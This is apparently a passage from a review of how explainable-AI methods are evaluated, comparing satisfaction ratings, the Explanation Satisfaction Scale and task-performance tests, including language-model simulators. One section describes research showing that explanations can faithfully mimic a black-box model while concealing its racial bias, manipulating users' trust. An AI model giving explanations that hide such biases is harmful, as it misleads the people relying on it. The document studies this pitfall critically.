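Usability researchers commonly distinguish effectiveness (whether people complete a task correctly), efficiency (how much time or effort it takes) and satisfaction. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000), in *Measuring Usability*, had 87 people solve 20 information retrieval tasks about programming problems. The time people took had a negligible correlation with the quality of their solutions. This result concerns efficiency, but the researchers concluded more broadly that nobody should assume, without evidence from the same domain, that any of the three measures can replace another.

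Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, used the raw data of 73 studies and found a correlation of only about .16 between effectiveness and satisfaction. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, analysed 90 usability tests and found much stronger correlations, between .44 and .60, among common measures taken for each task. When they used satisfaction ratings of the whole test instead, the correlations fell to between .16 and .24.

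Timing probably explains much of the difference. Someone who rates a task right after struggling with it can take the struggle into account, while a rating at the end of a session covers several tasks that may have gone differently. Hornbæk and Law also included more varied measures, some devised for a single study. Such measures are often less reliable, which weakens correlations.

It helps to convert these figures into the chance of making the right choice. If ratings and performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the better-rated of two randomly chosen cases also has the better performance with probability

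$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This gives about 55% for a correlation of .16, 65% for .44 and 70% for .60. Choosing by an end-of-session questionnaire would therefore be only slightly better than chance.

Even 65% may be too high for explanations. People using ordinary software can often tell whether they have succeeded, for example in booking a flight, but someone who mispredicts a network may never find out. The usability correlations also don't come from comparisons of explanation methods, so they are only a rough guide to how well ratings would work for choosing between them.

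### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Better questionnaires might make ratings more informative. With a single slider, people have to decide for themselves what "intuitive" means. Using several specific statements narrows the meaning and lets random errors partly cancel out. In the best-known example for AI explanations, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases the statements and adds a way to test whether a user who agrees with each one is right.

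| The user agrees that the explanation... | A possible test |
|---|---|
| lets them understand how the system works | Predicting its outputs on new inputs |
| is satisfying | None, because only the user can say |
| has enough detail | Answering questions that require the details |
| seems complete | Recognizing questions it cannot answer |
| tells them how to use the system | Using the system without help |
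| is useful to their goals | Comparing results with and without the explanation |
| shows how accurate the system is | Estimating its accuracy |
| lets them judge when to trust it | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones |

A researcher could test the claims in seven of the eight statements. The scale therefore mostly measures what people believe the explanation has done for them, and they could be wrong.

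Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements for measuring satisfaction. At a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. On average, about 80% of the computer scientists and 72% of the people with doctorates called a statement essential or useful. These shares correspond to .60 and .43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means half the judges. Hoffman and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of .50 but treat both figures as reasonably high agreement.

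They dropped the statement about irrelevant details because many judges found it confusing. It was also the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so without it, someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will appear satisfied.

The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of .86. Alpha measures how strongly people's answers to different statements correlate, with values near 1 indicating a very strong correlation. Hoffman and colleagues seem to have calculated it from the same 35 responses, which were about whether the statements belonged in the scale. If so, it does not show how consistently users answer when they rate an explanation. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* provides better evidence, reporting an alpha of .746 among people who rated explanations they had seen. That is adequate, but a general liking for the explanation could produce the same consistency.

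The published figures for the final check, the small comparison of good and bad texts described earlier, contain two inconsistencies. The test statistic (F = .455) implies a p-value of about .5, but the paper gives p < .08. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, since F = 4.55 would fit. The good texts also averaged 42.75 points, although the maximum is 40 (eight answers of at most 5 points each). The eight raters must have used a different version of the scale or scored it differently, so their results do not directly test the published scale.

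Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which is too confident given this evidence. Researchers still use it. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), a journal version of the earlier paper, offers its scales to other researchers, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reports giving all participants the eight statements, slightly reworded.

Some newer questionnaires have been tested more thoroughly. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) describes one developed with 1,440 people, using factor analysis to find and then confirm its structure. Factor analysis looks for groups of statements that people answer alike. The questionnaire measures whether people understand the attributes in a table, such as "debt ratio". They need to understand these before an explanation based on them can help. *XEQ Scale for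 Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) covers a person's whole experience with explanations, including learning and engagement.

Asking people to rate more qualities does not always produce more information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 scenarios on eight qualities, including completeness, fairness and trust. Scenarios that people rated highly on one quality usually scored well on most of the others. Schuff and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own factor analysis, where ratings of an explanation's usefulness, its consistency and the system's usability formed one group, and ratings of whether the answer was correct formed another.

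A well-tested scale measures satisfaction better than a single slider. But to find out whether satisfied users perform better, researchers need to compare scores on the scale with task performance, as Schuff, Adel and Vu did for their predictability questionnaire. Asking experts about the wording and checking that answers are consistent cannot show this.

### Explanations that mislead

The most serious argument against ratings is that people can rate an explanation more highly because it leaves out something important. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, point out that an explanation of a black box, a model whose workings users cannot see, can closely match the model's behaviour without revealing its biases. For example, if a model uses a defendant's race to recommend bail, and race is strongly correlated with neighbourhood, a rule that mentions only neighbourhood might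 reproduce almost all of the model's recommendations.

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in a user study with domain experts that misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust. According to Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. Anyone who picked the explanations that produced the most trust would have picked the misleading ones.

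In defence of ratings, these participants responded sensibly to what they had read, and an ordinary prediction task could be misleading in the same way. As with the loan explanations that mentioned income instead of postcode, someone who learned the neighbourhood rule would predict the model's outputs well unless the test included enough cases where the two factors lead to different predictions. Trust ratings can't be corrected in a similar way, because participants don't know that anything is missing.

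Plausible explanations do not always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

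Empty explanations have also had mixed effects on self-reports in two 2019 experiments that Shymanski and colleagues cite. Eiband and others found that placebic explanations increased trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. Nourani and others found that confidence differed significantly between people who saw meaningful heatmaps and people who saw meaningless ones. Perhaps the heatmaps were easier to judge, because people can see when a heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of a photograph but may have no way to check a fluent sentence.

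### Tuning explanations to please raters

If developers compete for high ratings, the ratings may become less informative. Suppose a rating is the sum of two independent parts: how much the explanation really helps, which varies between methods with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and how polished it looks, which varies with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The correlation between ratings and real help is then

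$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_p^2}}.$$

When methods vary equally in real help and polish, the correlation between self-reported helpfulness and real help is .71. If developers work mainly on polish until methods vary three times as much in polish as in help, the correlation falls to .32, although raters use the questionnaire as before. The correlation could become negative if developers gave up some help to gain polish.

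This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target. Schuff and colleagues looked for the effect in HotpotQA, a public ranking that automatically scores how accurately systems answer questions and select sentences as supporting evidence. Over successive 12-month windows, the correlation between this score and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to low and even negative. The comparison included only ten real systems, so each window contained few, and the decline could have other causes.

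The HotpotQA systems were competing for an automatic score, so the result is only indirect evidence about what would happen if developers optimized for ratings. Developers could also exploit a performance task by writing explanations that give away the test answers. Goodhart's law is a good reason not to rely on any single measure, but it does not by itself favour accuracy over ratings.

### The weaknesses of performance tasks

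Prediction tasks make people pay more attention to explanations than they would in ordinary work. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis, so someone making real decisions may barely look at an explanation they would study carefully in a prediction task. In their experiments, people predicted what the AI would do equally well with both kinds of explanation, but when making decisions, they caught its mistakes less often with one kind than with the other. A good result on a simplified task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people with their actual work.

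The difficulty of the task matters as much as its type. Borowski and colleagues found 82% accuracy with feature visualizations, but on a deliberately easy task. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme photographs, accuracy was close to chance. A rating of only moderately intuitive could therefore be a fairer indication of how useful feature visualizations are in everyday use than the 82% figure.

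Borowski and colleagues note that researchers have no absolute measure of how good an explanation method is, so they can only compare methods within a study. If accuracy is 82% on one task and 67% on another, researchers can infer little about which explanations were better. This limitation applies to both ratings and accuracy, though researchers sometimes overlook it for accuracy.

Replacing human participants with language models makes performance tests cheaper. In automated simulatability, a language model called the simulator reads a task description, usually with some explained examples, and predicts another model's outputs on new texts. But in September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported that simulators can score well while making little use of the explanations.

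As in Hase and Bansal's test, the model being explained was right on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the model on at least 40% of its errors. Perhaps the simulators and the model made similar mistakes on ambiguous texts.

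For three of the four simulators, explanations raised scores only slightly, and the fourth reversed this pattern. Very different explanations could also get the same score. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" mainly by words that counted against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used words that counted in favour, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 71.2%. Most people would presumably find the second explanation clearer, so their ratings would show a difference that the simulator's scores did not.

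An earlier attempt to prevent this shortcut replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that simulators would have to learn the labels' meanings from the explanations. The researchers exposed a flaw in this approach by adding a fake method that explained each prediction by naming the original class, for example "surgeon". The fake method scored higher than every real one, although it only let the simulator decode the labels and gave no information about how the model made its predictions.

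These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were much weaker than the best models of 2026. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them. The researchers stress that their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the task was harder to solve directly.

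Human participants can also solve the task directly instead of predicting the model's output. In both cases, researchers could discover the problem because the task had right answers and a baseline without explanations. They can then choose better items or add a fake explanation as a control. A satisfaction score gives no comparable sign of a problem. But a simulator cannot replace human ratings of effort, because it doesn't get tired or decide that an explanation isn't worth reading.

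### Which claims each measure can support

Schuff and colleagues recommend collecting participants' comments along with both ratings and task performance, because researchers cannot infer ratings from performance or performance from ratings. Shymanski and colleagues agree that nobody should rely on ratings alone. Buçinca and colleagues want performance tested on real decisions and warn against relying on tasks in which people predict a model's output, which Schuff and colleagues include among their suggested measures. Each task is reasonable for a different purpose. Predicting outputs is the right test for an engineer who needs to anticipate a model's failures, while explanations meant for doctors should be tested on whether they improve diagnoses.

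Schuff and colleagues also advise against averaging the measures. An explanation that scores 80 for satisfaction and 60 for accuracy has the same average as one that scores 60 and 80, although the two suit different needs. The researchers propose ranking systems by *Pareto fronts* instead. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They then remove those systems and repeat the process to find the second front.

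Ranking systems by Pareto front avoids having to decide how much accuracy to trade for satisfaction, but one good score can be enough to put a system on the first front. When Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 systems this way on six human measures, including usability, effort and completion time, the first front included an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting facts. It would be sensible to set minimum standards, such as an acceptable level of accuracy, and rank only the systems that meet them.

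The evidence a study needs depends on the claim, as the table shows.

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|
| People find the explanation intuitive or satisfying | Ratings from the intended users |
| The explanation is tiring to use | Ratings of effort, ideally with response times |
| People will use it in practice | Records of use when they are free to ignore it |
| It helps people predict the model | Accuracy compared with a group that had no explanation, on realistic inputs |
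| It helps people decide | Results on the real task, including cases where the AI is wrong |
| It describes the model accurately | Tests of the model itself, since neither ratings nor performance is enough |

Calling an explanation "helpful" can mean several things. If it means that people say the explanation helped them, a questionnaire is enough evidence. If it means that the explanation helps people do something better, a high rating is a reason to test whether it does, but a low rating is not a good enough reason to skip the test.
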